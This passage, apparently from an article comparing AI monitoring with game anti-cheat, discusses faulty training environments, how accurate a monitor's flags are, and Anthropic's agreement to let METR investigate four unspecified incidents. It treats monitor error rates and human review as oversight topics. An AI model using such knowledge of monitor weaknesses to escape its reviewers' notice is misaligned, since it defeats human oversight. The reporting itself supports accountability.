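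These faults were not rare. During a month-long freeze on changes, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. If a tenth of environments are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, about 91% of its flags will be correct. Reviewers should dismiss such flags much less readily than flags for a one-in-a-million violation. This supports the lesson from games that human review helps only if the reviewers catch the monitor's mistakes without adding too many of their own.

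Outside review may become an advantage of AI monitoring over anti-cheat. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents. METR will have access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's October disclosures underscored the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny. METR may be able to find incidents that Anthropic missed, whereas outsiders still have to take Riot's and Activision's figures largely on trust.
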